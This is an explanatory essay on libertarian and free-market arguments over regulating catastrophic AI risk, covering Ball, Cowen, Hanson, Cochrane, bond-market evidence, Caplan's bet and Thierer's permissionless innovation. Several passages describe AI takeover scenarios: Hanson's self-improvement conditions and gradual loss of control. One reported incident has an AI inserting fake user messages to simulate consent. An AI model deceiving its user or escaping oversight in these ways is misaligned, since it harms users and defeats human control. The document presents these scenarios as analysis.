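# Libertarian and free-market arguments over regulating catastrophic AI risk

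## Who the free-market camp are and what they disagree about

Libertarians and other defenders of free markets have made many of the arguments in the American debate over whether government should regulate artificial intelligence (AI) to prevent catastrophes. Most in this camp oppose new rules, but some who start from much the same principles want the state to act on catastrophic risk and very little else in AI. The dispute became practical in 2024, when California's legislature passed a safety bill for the largest AI models, and it had reached Congress and the White House by mid-2026.

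Only a small part of AI law concerns catastrophe. State lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects ranging from deepfakes to rogue AI systems (Curl and Rozenshtein, *Mapping AI Policy*, 2026). Journalists call both Colorado's law on bias in automated decisions and California's law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) landmark AI legislation, though the two address entirely different harms. A free-market writer can therefore reject nearly every AI bill and still support one aimed at mass-casualty attacks. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, takes this position in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He opposes "literally almost all AI regulation" but makes an exception for catastrophic risk.

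### The terms of the debate

Libertarians believe that force, including the state's, is justified only, or almost only, to protect people and property. On this view, the police may arrest someone who commits fraud with a chatbot, but the state should leave the chatbot's design to its maker. Classical liberals have similar leanings but accept a limited state that provides defence, courts and some public goods. They might welcome a government laboratory that tests how useful AI models are for cyberattacks. The boundary between the two groups is loose. Ball, who calls himself both, says "classical liberal" is mainly a term grown-up libertarians use to distinguish themselves from adolescent ones.

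Catastrophic risk means the chance of very large harm, such as mass deaths or billions of dollars in damage, from the misuse or failure of an AI system, as when a criminal gang uses a model to shut down hospitals across a country. Existential risk means the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and the usual AI example is a system that permanently escapes human control. Ball instead uses "catastrophic" only for harm that people cause by misusing AI, and "existential" for the idea that an AI will itself want to kill or enslave humanity. An accident, such as an AI agent bringing down a power grid by mistake, fits neither of his definitions, but it is catastrophic in the wider and more common sense that matters for most of the laws in dispute.

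A negative externality is an uncompensated cost that an activity imposes on people who have no part in it. Ball gives an AI example. Suppose an attacker uses a model released by Anthropic, an AI developer Ball values at $800 billion, to do $5 trillion of damage. Even if the victims sued and took the whole company, they would recover 16 cents on the dollar and bear the other $4.2 trillion themselves. The company also has little reason to spend money today to prevent losses beyond what it could pay. Externalities are a standard justification for state action in market economics, so someone can support regulation on this ground without giving up any belief in markets.

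An ex ante rule is a legal duty that applies before any harm occurs, such as a duty to check before release whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. Ex post liability is a legal responsibility to pay for harm after it occurs, as when the victims of an AI-assisted attack win damages from the developer. The two overlap. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, not only compensates people after harm but also helps prevent it, because the prospect of a lawsuit changes what companies do now.

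An AI licensing requirement would make it illegal for a company to train or release a model before an agency had approved it. American federal law has no such requirement. The executive order on frontier models that President Trump signed in June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary scheme under which developers can show new models to the government. It states that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

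Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Congress could, for example, pass its own statute on frontier models and forbid California from enforcing a different one. A president cannot do this by executive order alone, and the December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), works indirectly. It directs the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and two presidential advisers to draft a preempting statute for Congress to consider. It also ties some federal grants to states' conduct.

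### The organisations and their funders

Much of the camp's writing on AI comes from eight organisations and a magazine. The Cato Institute, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, *Reason* magazine and the Reason Foundation are libertarian. Cato is a general think tank in Washington that the industrialist Charles Koch co-founded. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, also in Washington, campaigns against federal regulation across many industries. The Reason Foundation publishes *Reason*, a magazine of journalism and opinion, and separately employs policy analysts, so an article in the magazine does not represent the foundation's position.

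The other five favour markets and employ libertarians, but are not libertarian as institutions. The Mercatus Center is a research centre for free-market economists at George Mason University in Virginia. The R Street Institute is a Washington think tank that favours limited government. Its issue page *Permissionless Innovation* is about the principle that people may try new technology without prior approval unless someone makes a strong case that it would cause serious harm. The Abundance Institute, based in Utah, promotes emerging technologies. The American Enterprise Institute is older and more conservative; The Washington Times (2020) called it "free-market" and Cato "libertarian". The Foundation for American Innovation, formerly the Lincoln Network, works on technology policy from the political right.

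Google gives money to all eight groups, which appear on its 2025 list of those receiving the most substantial contributions from its American public policy team. Meta names six of them among the outside groups it worked with in 2025, omitting R Street and the Reason Foundation. It calls that list representative, so it may have worked with those two as well. Meta says it sometimes supports such groups' events, but that this doesn't mean it endorses their views.

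Large technology companies have long funded free-market think tanks. MapLight's *Facebook, Google and Amazon Pour Money Into Policy Shops* reported that Google and Facebook had funded Cato and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, and that scholars at the American Enterprise Institute do not know who funds it. *Google and the Koch Network*, by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, counted at least 22 conservative and libertarian organisations that had taken money since 2010 from both Google and the Koch donor network, including the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Mercatus. Campaign for Accountability's *New Searchable Database Shows Which Groups Get Big Tech Funding* lists Mercatus among 58 groups that each received contributions from Google, Facebook and Amazon.

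Some of the harshest criticism of these ties has come from the right. In 2020 Google threatened to remove *The Federalist*, a conservative website, from its advertising platform. Ben Domenech, the site's co-founder, complained that nobody at Cato or the American Enterprise Institute had defended it. The Washington Times reported that he called the think tanks "wholly owned subsidiaries of Big Tech."

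The public record does not support a claim that strong. Neither Google nor Meta states amounts, so an outsider cannot tell from their lists whether a grant pays for one conference or half a research programme. Google's list also includes the American Civil Liberties Union, the Brookings Institution and the left-of-centre Center for American Progress, which looks more like paying for access across the political spectrum than buying support for a single doctrine. An outsider also cannot predict a scholar's views on catastrophic risk from the funding. Ball, for example, joined the Foundation for American Innovation in 2025, and he argues for regulating the companies' most advanced products even though both companies list that foundation. Still, a think tank that argues against rules for an industry while taking that industry's money has a conflict of interest, and readers are right to want it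 disclosed.

### How likely, whether it would work, and by what right

Members of the camp often talk past one another because whether government should regulate AI to prevent catastrophe involves at least three separate questions: how likely a catastrophe is, whether the state could make it less likely, and whether the state would be justified in using force to try.

These three questions call for different kinds of evidence. The likelihood of catastrophe is a forecasting question that depends on what AI systems can do, who has access to them and how well the defences hold. Whether the state could help depends on whether a regulator would know enough, act quickly enough and stay independent of the companies it oversees. Whether the state has the right to act is a moral question about coercing people who have so far harmed nobody.

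People can agree on one of these questions and disagree on the others. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in ten may still oppose an AI agency, expecting it to slow the careful companies and leave the reckless ones alone. Someone else may grant that the agency would work but object that the developers have wronged no one. A third person may think the danger small and still accept a minor precaution. The case for regulation is also harder to make than the case against it, because supporters need a favourable answer to all three questions, while an opponent needs to reject only one. People can therefore sign the same letter against a bill for quite different reasons, and a reply that satisfies one signatory may not satisfy another.

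Ball doubts that AI will kill everyone, and he opposes pauses and bans on its development. But he considers catastrophic misuse a present danger, because AI systems already exist that might let attackers cripple hospitals, banks and power plants. He also expects AI help with biological weapons to become a real problem soon. He thinks the state has a right to act on such threats because national defence is one of the main reasons for having a state.

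Ball supports regulation despite a gloomy view of the state's ability. He expects the national-security agencies, once they understand frontier AI, to try to keep it for themselves, an outcome he calls the ultimate dystopia. He wants private institutions to shield developers from some of that government pressure. His argument rests less on trust in regulators than on a prediction that the state will step in whatever libertarians say, so those who fear it should help set the limits. If the state would in fact have left frontier AI alone, much of his case fails, although his points about defence and unpayable damages would remain.

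Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, gives contrasting answers in *The AI Future* (2026), a commentary on Cato's website. He declines to estimate the odds of catastrophe. He regards quoting one's "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the odds that AI causes a cataclysm, as a distraction from decades of ordinary adjustment in schools, courts and workplaces. (Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, put hers at around 15 per cent.) He argues that typical regulatory regimes are inadequate because companies revise their tools faster than any committee can follow. He would have government run pilot programmes, put expiry dates on its rules and drop what fails. He would also limit the state's right to act by protecting fundamental freedoms, including the freedoms to work, to worship and to exchange ideas, from "unnecessary and unjustified government intervention",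 however popular. He does not say what would justify an intervention, which is the question that most needs an answer for catastrophic risk.

Both men reject talk of certain doom and distrust conventional regulators, but they disagree about whether catastrophic misuse is near enough and grave enough to deserve its own rules. Frazier's method of trying, measuring and revising works much better for harms from which a society can recover and learn than for a $5 trillion cyberattack. Curl and Rozenshtein argue more generally that prevention is more valuable when a harm is hard to reverse. But they also caution that prevention requires lawmakers to predict the harm, and that with a technology as general as AI, lawmakers may well write the rule too broadly.

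Ball complains that libertarians who share his fear of the state have mostly resorted to denying that catastrophic risks exist. Ball is describing his opponents, and the description fits Frazier badly, since Frazier's commentary nowhere says that the risk is nil. Opinion on the likelihood of catastrophe has also shifted with events. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with cyber capabilities that *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) calls unprecedented. Bullock says that Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security, changed their words and actions remarkably after the announcement.

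### The main legal events

The arguments attach to a short run of bills, votes and orders:

- September 29, 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), would have required developers of large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm.
- July 1, 2025: the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
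- September 29, 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier models.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, which also deals with the safety of frontier models.
- December 11, 2025: President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directed against state AI laws.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government access to the most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.
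- June 4, 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, which includes a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- July 23, 2026: House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill on audits and transparency reports drawn from that draft, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.
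- September 17, 2026: eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer and none had reached the House floor, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

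## Why many market-oriented economists doubt AI catastrophe

Several of the best-known doubters of AI catastrophe are economists who favour markets. Tyler Cowen, Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan teach at George Mason University, and John Cochrane is at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Their arguments differ. Cowen thinks nobody can forecast what AI will do, Hanson finds one particular forecast far-fetched, Cochrane distrusts regulators' foresight, and a younger group of economists looks at bond prices. Most of this work concerns existential risk and has much less bearing on a criminal who uses a model to shut down hospitals.

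### Cowen's radical uncertainty

Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argues that people are bad at predicting the medium- and long-term results of radical inventions, including AI. Nobody at the beginning of printing or of fossil fuels had much idea of the changes to come. Cowen therefore recommends responding to forecasts of extinction with "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. He also gives a reason to distrust one's own pessimism. Destruction is easier to describe than the countless adjustments that hold a society together, so people who argue about the far future for long enough tend to talk themselves into pessimism.

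The weak step in this argument is inferring that extinction is improbable because we don't know what AI will do. Suppose fifty chains of events could end in human extinction, each with a 0.2 per cent chance, and no two could happen together. Each is unlikely, but the total risk is 10 per cent. Someone who has no idea what AI will do has no grounds for calling extinction a distant possibility, because that is already an estimate.

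Cowen's historical argument is about an invention's whole effect on society, which is much harder to foresee than a particular fault. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* gave the example of a nuclear power plant. Engineers can predict that a certain design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to civilisation.

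Cowen's other main premise is that Americans have lived through an unusual period of physical safety and slow technological change, which he expects to end whatever happens to AI. People who refuse AI, he argues, will face the upheaval anyway and "quite possibly get nothing in return". He concludes that "we should take the plunge", since accepting AI may bring cheap intelligence, help against other existential risks and a longer American lead over China.

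This argument works against people who want to return to the world of 2019, but few in the dispute want that. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had studied economic growth and existential risk, accepted that society would go ahead with AI and asked what else to do. His *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* compared the choice to the Covid pandemic, when loud camps argued for endless lockdown or none, and the best answer was to develop vaccines quickly. For AI, he proposed a billion-dollar effort on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what their operators intend. He also wanted AI companies to let independent auditors test powerful models, and to hold back any that had catastrophic abilities and failed the safety checks.

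Aschenbrenner's best point accepts Cowen's uncertainty. He argued that advanced AI will be an enormously powerful weapon, and that nobody needs a detailed story about accidental nuclear war to want reliable control over nuclear weapons. Uncertainty about how control might fail is a reason to improve it. Cowen partly agrees, since he supports alignment research and has funded some of it.

Aschenbrenner also attacked Cowen's record. A year earlier, Cowen had dismissed forecasts that human-level AI might come soon, arguing that nobody could predict such a thing. AI then advanced quickly. The people who had predicted that progress were often building the systems themselves, and many worried about controlling them. Aschenbrenner put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5 per cent over twenty years.

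That record deserves some weight, but less than Aschenbrenner gives it, because predicting that models will improve is a different skill from predicting that they will escape control. *Red-teaming existential risk from AI* draws on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting research to argue that experts consistently overestimate the dangers in their own field, and that forecasts may be reasonable up to about five years ahead but are almost useless for policy beyond that. The five-year limit counts against warnings about 2100, but it is a weaker objection to the AI researchers who now warn about the end of this decade.

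### The demand for a model

Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, linked to an interview in which he argued that people worried about AI catastrophe needed a more convincing case and were too willing to give up freedom to reduce an uncertain risk. That year he also complained that two decades of discussion had produced no formal model of how AI would destroy humanity. He pointed out that climate scientists publish models whose assumptions outsiders can inspect and dispute.

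Asking for a written model of AI catastrophe is reasonable, because a model shows which step the conclusion depends on, and long informal arguments can hide that step. But the lack of a model is weak evidence that the danger is small. Economists had written little about AI extinction because few of them had thought about it, and they would have written as little whether the risk were 0.01 per cent or 20 per cent.

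Models of a sort did exist, including one Aschenbrenner built in 2020. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) describes it as a model in which society chooses between technology that raises consumption and technology that lowers the risk of death. Existential risk rises while people are poor enough to put consumption first, then falls as they come to value safety more than extra consumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI, weighing faster growth against the chance of extinction. It finds that society invests far too little in AI safety, though the results are extremely sensitive to how much people dislike risk.

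Both models calculate how much danger is worth accepting for a given amount of growth. Neither fully answers Cowen's challenge, because neither derives the probability that AI kills everyone from facts about how developers build it. The reply that policy often has to proceed without such a derivation also remains valid.

### Hanson on sudden takeoff

Hanson attacks a specific story. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety who thinks superhuman AI will probably kill everyone, argued in a long online debate with Hanson in 2008 that a single AI system might learn to improve itself. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next, and within weeks or even hours it could outstrip the rest of the world. The two called this "foom". Hanson returned to it in *AI Risk, Again* (2023), after ChatGPT had revived the fear. He argued that the story needs a whole series of unlikely things to be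 true, roughly these:

- Developers set a system to improving itself, and it finds a method far better than any before.
- The gains continue over an enormous range and spread to almost every useful skill, while rivals fail to match them.
- The owners do not notice, or notice too late.
- The system changes from a tool into an agent with plans of its own.
- Its aims drift so far that it is willing to kill everyone.

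If each condition had a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario would have a probability of about 3 per cent. At 25 per cent each, the probability would be 0.1 per cent. Hanson thinks some of the conditions are much less likely than that, because of how innovation usually works. Most progress comes from many small improvements that spread through copying and trade. Firms and countries grow alongside one another, and no inventor working at a single site has ever found an improvement large enough to overtake the world economy. Companies also test and monitor the products they sell, and would have strong reason to monitor one that was improving hourly.

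The multiplication is valid only if disaster requires every item on the list, and many worrying scenarios don't involve foom. Many AI systems from many companies might gradually take over decisions until people could no longer take them back, or a terrorist might use an obedient model to design a pathogen. Hanson's argument gives no reason to think the second danger is less likely. He accepts something like the first, and expects our descendants, including artificial ones, to eventually hold values we would dislike, as descendants generally have. He is judging whether we should mind that outcome, not claiming that it won't happen.

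Hanson's historical premise may not hold for AI. Unlike earlier technologies such as the steam engine, AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors. If that part grows large enough, the past pace of innovation becomes a poor guide to the future. Close competition among several companies would still support his view. He has nonetheless proposed that the law handle foom through liability.

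### Cochrane on what regulators can foresee

In *AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax* (2024), Cochrane argued against regulating AI before people had experience with it, because nobody has ever correctly foreseen the social and political consequences of a major technology, from movable type to social media. Historians still disagree about those consequences centuries later. Governments have made useful safety rules after people gained experience with a technology and could compare costs with benefits. He asked whether a regulator looking at aeroplanes in 1910 could have written the rules for a modern airliner without preventing air travel from developing.

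The argument assumes that regulators cannot foresee the harm, that society will have time to learn from early accidents, and that rules written in ignorance do serious damage of their own. All three assumptions are plausible for effects on jobs or democracy, which are Cochrane's main concern.

The first two arguments are weaker when applied to catastrophic risk. A laboratory can test before release whether a model finds and exploits software flaws, so at least some harms can be foreseen. Learning from accidents, like Frazier's method of trying and revising, works only if society survives the harm, as it survived each early air crash.

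Learning from experience can also be a reason to go slowly. Chow and his co-authors cite work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman on a technology that might cause a disaster short of extinction. If society cannot reverse its adoption of the technology, the best course is to adopt it gradually and watch what happens. Cochrane could fairly answer that no government knows the right pace, but that argument is about the competence of the state and does not address the size of the danger.

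### What interest rates imply

Unlike most pundits, bond traders have money at stake. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates show what traders expect from transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

The mechanism is consumption smoothing. People prefer a fairly even standard of living to famine followed by feast. If they expect to be vastly richer in ten years, they have little reason to save today, and if they expect to be dead they have none. Either way savings become scarce, and borrowers must pay more for them. Economists write the relationship as

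r = ρ + σg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future (including the chance that they won't live to see it), σ is how strongly they want to smooth consumption, and g is the growth rate.

If people discount the future by 1 per cent a year, and the real interest rate equals that discount rate plus economic growth, then ordinary growth of 2 per cent gives a real rate of 3 per cent. If AI raised growth to 30 per cent a year, the real rate would be 31 per cent. A steady 10 per cent yearly chance of human extinction would add about ten percentage points, because people would discount the future more heavily. Real rates in the data that Chow and his co-authors used never rose above 5 per cent, and the American 30-year real rate was 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022.

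Because the future of AI is uncertain, another version of the model used probabilities. Transformative AI had a 2 per cent chance of arriving in each year to 2030, and the annual chance later rose to 4 per cent. If it arrived, it had a 15 per cent chance of wiping out humanity and an 85 per cent chance of raising growth to 30 per cent. The 30-year real interest rate came out at 5.9 per cent, against 2.8 per cent in a world with no prospect of such AI. An even chance of transformative AI by 2027 would have added 13 percentage points to the rate.

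Chow and colleagues argue that either transformative AI is probably decades away, or markets are badly wrong and anyone who knows better can profit. They estimate that a bet against American government bonds alone had about $1 trillion at stake. They lean towards trusting the market, but offer the argument as one piece of evidence among several.

Some evidence supports the mechanism. Countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher real rates. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened people's lives, they saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. None of this evidence measures how bond markets price the risk of the world ending, and Chow and his co-authors found essentially no research that does.

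The result gives sceptics about catastrophe limited support, because it is mainly about timing. When Chow and his co-authors raised the assumed chance that transformative AI would be lethal from zero to 100 per cent, the predicted rate rose only from 5.8 to 6.3 per cent. Low rates therefore suggest that traders do not expect transformative AI soon, but they are almost no evidence about whether it would be safe. A disaster that people survive probably pushes rates down, because frightened people save more. A trader who expected a $5 trillion cyberattack, for example, might well buy government bonds. The price argument therefore gives no reason to doubt survivable catastrophes, which are the kind that most of the disputed laws address.

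Interest rates might not rise even if people expect explosive growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. The 2023 paper by Chow and colleagues concedes a related point, that if growth brings wonderful new goods, an extra dollar might stay valuable however rich people became, and they would keep saving.

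A deeper reply is that markets could not price extinction at all. The efficient market hypothesis (EMH) holds that prices reflect public information because informed traders profit by correcting mistakes. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* argues that a trader who is right about extinction cannot enjoy the profit. Imagine an asset that pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. If everyone will by then be dead or too rich to care, nobody will want to hold it on the last day, so nobody will pay for it the day before, and so on back to the present. An investor who foresees extinction will instead spend more, but one person's spending is too small relative to the world's savings to move interest rates. That would take something like tens of millions of people doing the same.

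A comment on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the forum post, adds that no analyst is paid to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1 per cent or 10 per cent. Chow and his co-authors answer that a bet on interest rates can pay off before the world ends, provided other traders recognise the danger in time, and that only a very sudden takeoff would rule this out. This partly answers the objection, but the bet then depends on when other people start worrying about AI. One commenter on the EMH essay observed that other believers have ignored bonds and bought shares in AI companies.

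The argument is therefore much weaker evidence against extinction than it was, though it is still some evidence against explosive growth in the near future. Its published figures date from the end of 2022, so anyone using it now needs current rates.

### Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky

Caplan, a libertarian who likes to settle arguments with bets, has bet against extinction. He paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world before January 1, 2030.

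A pessimist who wins an ordinary bet on the end of the world can never collect, so Caplan and Yudkowsky agreed that Caplan, the optimist, would pay first. Yudkowsky can spend the money while the world lasts, and he has to repay it only if he is wrong. The bet is in effect a loan to Yudkowsky at about 5.5 per cent a year after inflation.

Chow and colleagues give a starker example of the same logic. Someone who sees a 50 per cent chance of extinction next year, and can borrow $10 at no interest, expects to repay only $5 on average. The lender would have to charge 100 per cent interest to make the loan unattractive.

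Suppose Caplan and Yudkowsky could each earn 2 per cent a year after inflation by investing the money in their bet. Caplan's $100 would grow to about $129 by 2030, so Yudkowsky's promise of $200 is a fair exchange if the chance of survival is about 65 per cent. The bet therefore shows that Caplan puts the chance of doom below about 35 per cent and Yudkowsky puts it above. Caplan could have taken it while believing in a 10 per cent risk, which would justify a great deal of precaution. Collecting in 2030 would not prove that the risk was small, because people can also survive a large risk.

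### The sceptics in September 2026

Doubt about AI catastrophe remained the prevailing view at some libertarian institutions in the autumn of 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Huddleston (2026) argued in a Cato Institute post, *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, that there are already better solutions than shutting down innovation, and that they balance the risks while letting beneficial technology advance. Steven Greenhut discussed the same warnings in a Reason column, *Is AI Going To Wipe Out Humanity? Don't Build That Bunker Yet*.

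Greenhut concedes a good deal to those who worry about AI. He describes a chatbot that flattered him and then refused to correct an error about a book he had written. He also cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British group that counted 1,664 real-world incidents of lost control in 2026, including one in which an AI inserted fake messages from its user to simulate consent. But he argues that legislators who struggle to reform the Department of Motor Vehicles' computers cannot impose meaningful controls on systems that even their creators don't understand.

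If even the makers of AI don't understand it, that is a good reason to doubt a detailed technical code written by a legislature. But it weakens the case for doubting catastrophe, because a powerful machine is more alarming when its own makers don't understand it.

If the group has described the incident with the fake messages correctly, an AI worked around the person it was meant to serve, which is a mild form of the drift in the last condition on Hanson's list. Huddleston's "better solutions" would have to work on systems that sometimes behave this way. The incident does not resemble a takeover, however, and Hanson could fairly note that people caught it. A count of 1,664 also does not give a rate without the number of times people used AI and nothing went wrong.

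### What follows from doubt alone

Doubt about catastrophe is enough reason to reject policies that depend on catastrophe being likely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand has little reason to support a costly worldwide halt to AI development, and good reason to reject any law justified only by a confident forecast of catastrophe.

Doubt about catastrophe is not enough to defeat cheaper measures. If a sceptic puts the chance of the $5 trillion cyberattack at 1 per cent a year, a rule that cut that chance by a tenth would prevent $5 billion of expected damage annually. At a chance of 0.1 per cent, it would still prevent $500 million. To oppose the rule, the sceptic must show that it would cost more than the damage it prevents, that it would not work, or that the state has no right to impose it. Despite his agnosticism, Cowen had come to accept a limited role for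 government by 2026.

The stronger free-market conclusions depend on further assumptions. Waiting for harm before regulating works only if the first harm is survivable, and relying on the courts works only if the defendant can pay. Letting developers release what they like unless someone proves a danger requires a view about who should bear the burden of proof when nobody knows the odds, and radical uncertainty is not a reason to place that burden on either side.

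## Permissionless innovation and the burden of proof

Until people know how dangerous a technology is, a default rule has to determine what they may do with it. Many free-market writers want that default to be permissionless innovation. Its main theorist is Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute who earlier worked at Cato and Mercatus. He developed the idea in a Mercatus book, *Permissionless Innovation* (second edition, 2016), which applied it to the internet, drones and driverless cars, and he later applied it to AI.

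### The principle and its exception

Thierer puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict an invention. They must make "a compelling case" that it will seriously harm society, and until they do, people may keep experimenting. Society can deal with any other problems later. Under this rule, a company that builds an AI model for designing new chemicals could release it without asking anyone, and an official who fears that poisoners will use it would need good evidence to stop the release.

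Thierer does not want to abolish regulation. In his 2017 Technology Liberation Front blog post *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything*, he writes that people who use the phrase rarely call for repealing any law, and that most of them mean something like "don't rush to regulate."

He defines the rival view, the precautionary principle, as the belief that government should curtail or forbid an innovation until its developers prove that it will cause no harm. This is a very strong form of the principle, which even a kitchen knife would fail. Under a weaker form, the possibility of serious harm can justify restrictions without proof that the harm will occur. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that the European Union's version weighs the costs of regulating against the costs of failing to regulate.

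Thierer's arguments are most effective against the strong form of the precautionary principle. His own position is closer to the weak form than his rhetoric suggests, because he also wants cost-benefit analysis and accepts some precaution. In his book, he agrees that governments rightly restrict uranium and bazookas, and he allows "at least a light version" of the principle where a technology threatens tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic harm. A table in the book adds that the harm should be highly probable. His main disagreement with moderate defenders of precaution is that he would let an experiment continue when the evidence is inconclusive, while they would sometimes stop it.

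### Hayek on knowledge and Wildavsky on error

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no central body can hold the knowledge an economy needs. That knowledge is spread among millions of people, and much of it concerns a particular place and moment. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers around the world use less, without needing to know why. A planner would have to learn every manufacturer's circumstances before deciding how much tin each should use.

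An official who decides in advance which uses of a technology to allow has the same difficulty. Thierer gives the example of a 1982 Massachusetts Institute of Technology handbook, which warned students that sending commercial email over ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner, was illegal. He suggests that the officials behind such limits probably could not imagine how businesses would use the network once the government opened it to commerce in the early 1990s.

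Hayek's argument explains why officials miss a technology's benefits better than it explains why they would miss a particular danger. Developers can test for some dangers before release, and a government can ask them for the results. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Market prices are also a poor guide to these dangers, because third parties would bear most of the loss from an attack. Officials would still face the knowledge problem when deciding how to act on the test results.

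The other support comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whose *Searching for Safety* (1988) Thierer quotes at length. Wildavsky attacked "trial without error", the demand that nobody try anything before knowing how it will turn out. Taken literally, this forbids all action. Even a looser version makes new things harder to try, so people never try some that would have reduced existing hazards. For instance, an agency that holds back a new drug for fear of side effects leaves patients with the disease.

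On this view, societies therefore become safer by repeatedly trying things and learning from the failures. Thierer cites Thomas Edison, who said his 10,000 failed light bulbs had proved that 10,000 ways would not work.

### What Thierer would use instead of new statutes

Thierer relies first on existing law. People can sue over defective products or invasions of privacy, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair and deceptive practices. These remedies mostly apply after harm has occurred. His support for lawsuits has limits, however, since he also praises Section 230 in his book. That 1996 provision shields online platforms from much of the liability for what their users post.

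For AI, Thierer adds "soft law", meaning informal rules, norms and agreements that are not legally binding. For example, engineering bodies write technical standards, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, has published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Thierer suggests that an international body might one day conduct voluntary audits of developers and award seals of approval. His model is the internet, whose engineers worked by "running code and rough consensus", continually improving their standards instead of waiting for everyone to agree.

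Soft law is quick to revise, and the people who write it usually understand the technology. But internet engineers had a strong reason to follow common standards, because a computer that ignored them could not connect to the others. A developer that skips an expensive safety test faces no such penalty and may reach the market first. Winter and Bullock accept that a consortium of AI companies might write better standards than any government, but object that it could not force a company that broke them to comply when billions of dollars were at stake.

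### The 2023 study of existential risk

Thierer (2023) addressed existential risks in an R Street study, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, three months after an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs. In response to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written that "our approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error", Thierer argues that precaution is not automatically the right default. He asks whether global control of AI is practical, and whether attempting it might create an even bigger danger.

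He mainly criticizes Bostrom's suggestion of worldwide surveillance to stop destructive acts in time. He argues that because the same research can serve good and bad ends, inspectors would have to watch scientists constantly and everywhere. Governments would not let a world body do this in their laboratories, and rogue states and terrorists would evade it. Scientists who feared for their trade secrets might abandon useful work, including work that reduces other risks. If the scheme did succeed, its operators would have the tools of a global tyranny.

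Treaties are less drastic, but Thierer finds their record poor:

- The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and immediately began a massive secret programme to build them.
- More than 30 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, refused to sign the 1997 treaty banning landmines.
- North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003, and in 2022 it took its turn leading the UN's Conference on Disarmament.

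He expects AI to be harder to control than uranium because code is intangible and researchers can do some of the work on ordinary computers.

The record is more mixed than this list suggests. By Thierer's own figures, the world had more than 63,000 nuclear weapons in the 1980s and fewer than 14,000 by 2023. He concedes that nobody can say how much of the success in containing them came from international agreements and how much from the expense of making them. The largest AI models also need vast numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count, and Thierer accepts narrow export controls on such hardware. But according to Winter and Bullock, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. A treaty that covered only the most expensive training runs could miss a model like that.

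The study ends with an example from 1951. According to Thierer, the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that year that human life would end before the close of the century unless a single world government held all the major weapons. No such government formed, and humanity survived. Thierer sees the same fatalism in today's proposals for global control of AI and expects countries to muddle through again.

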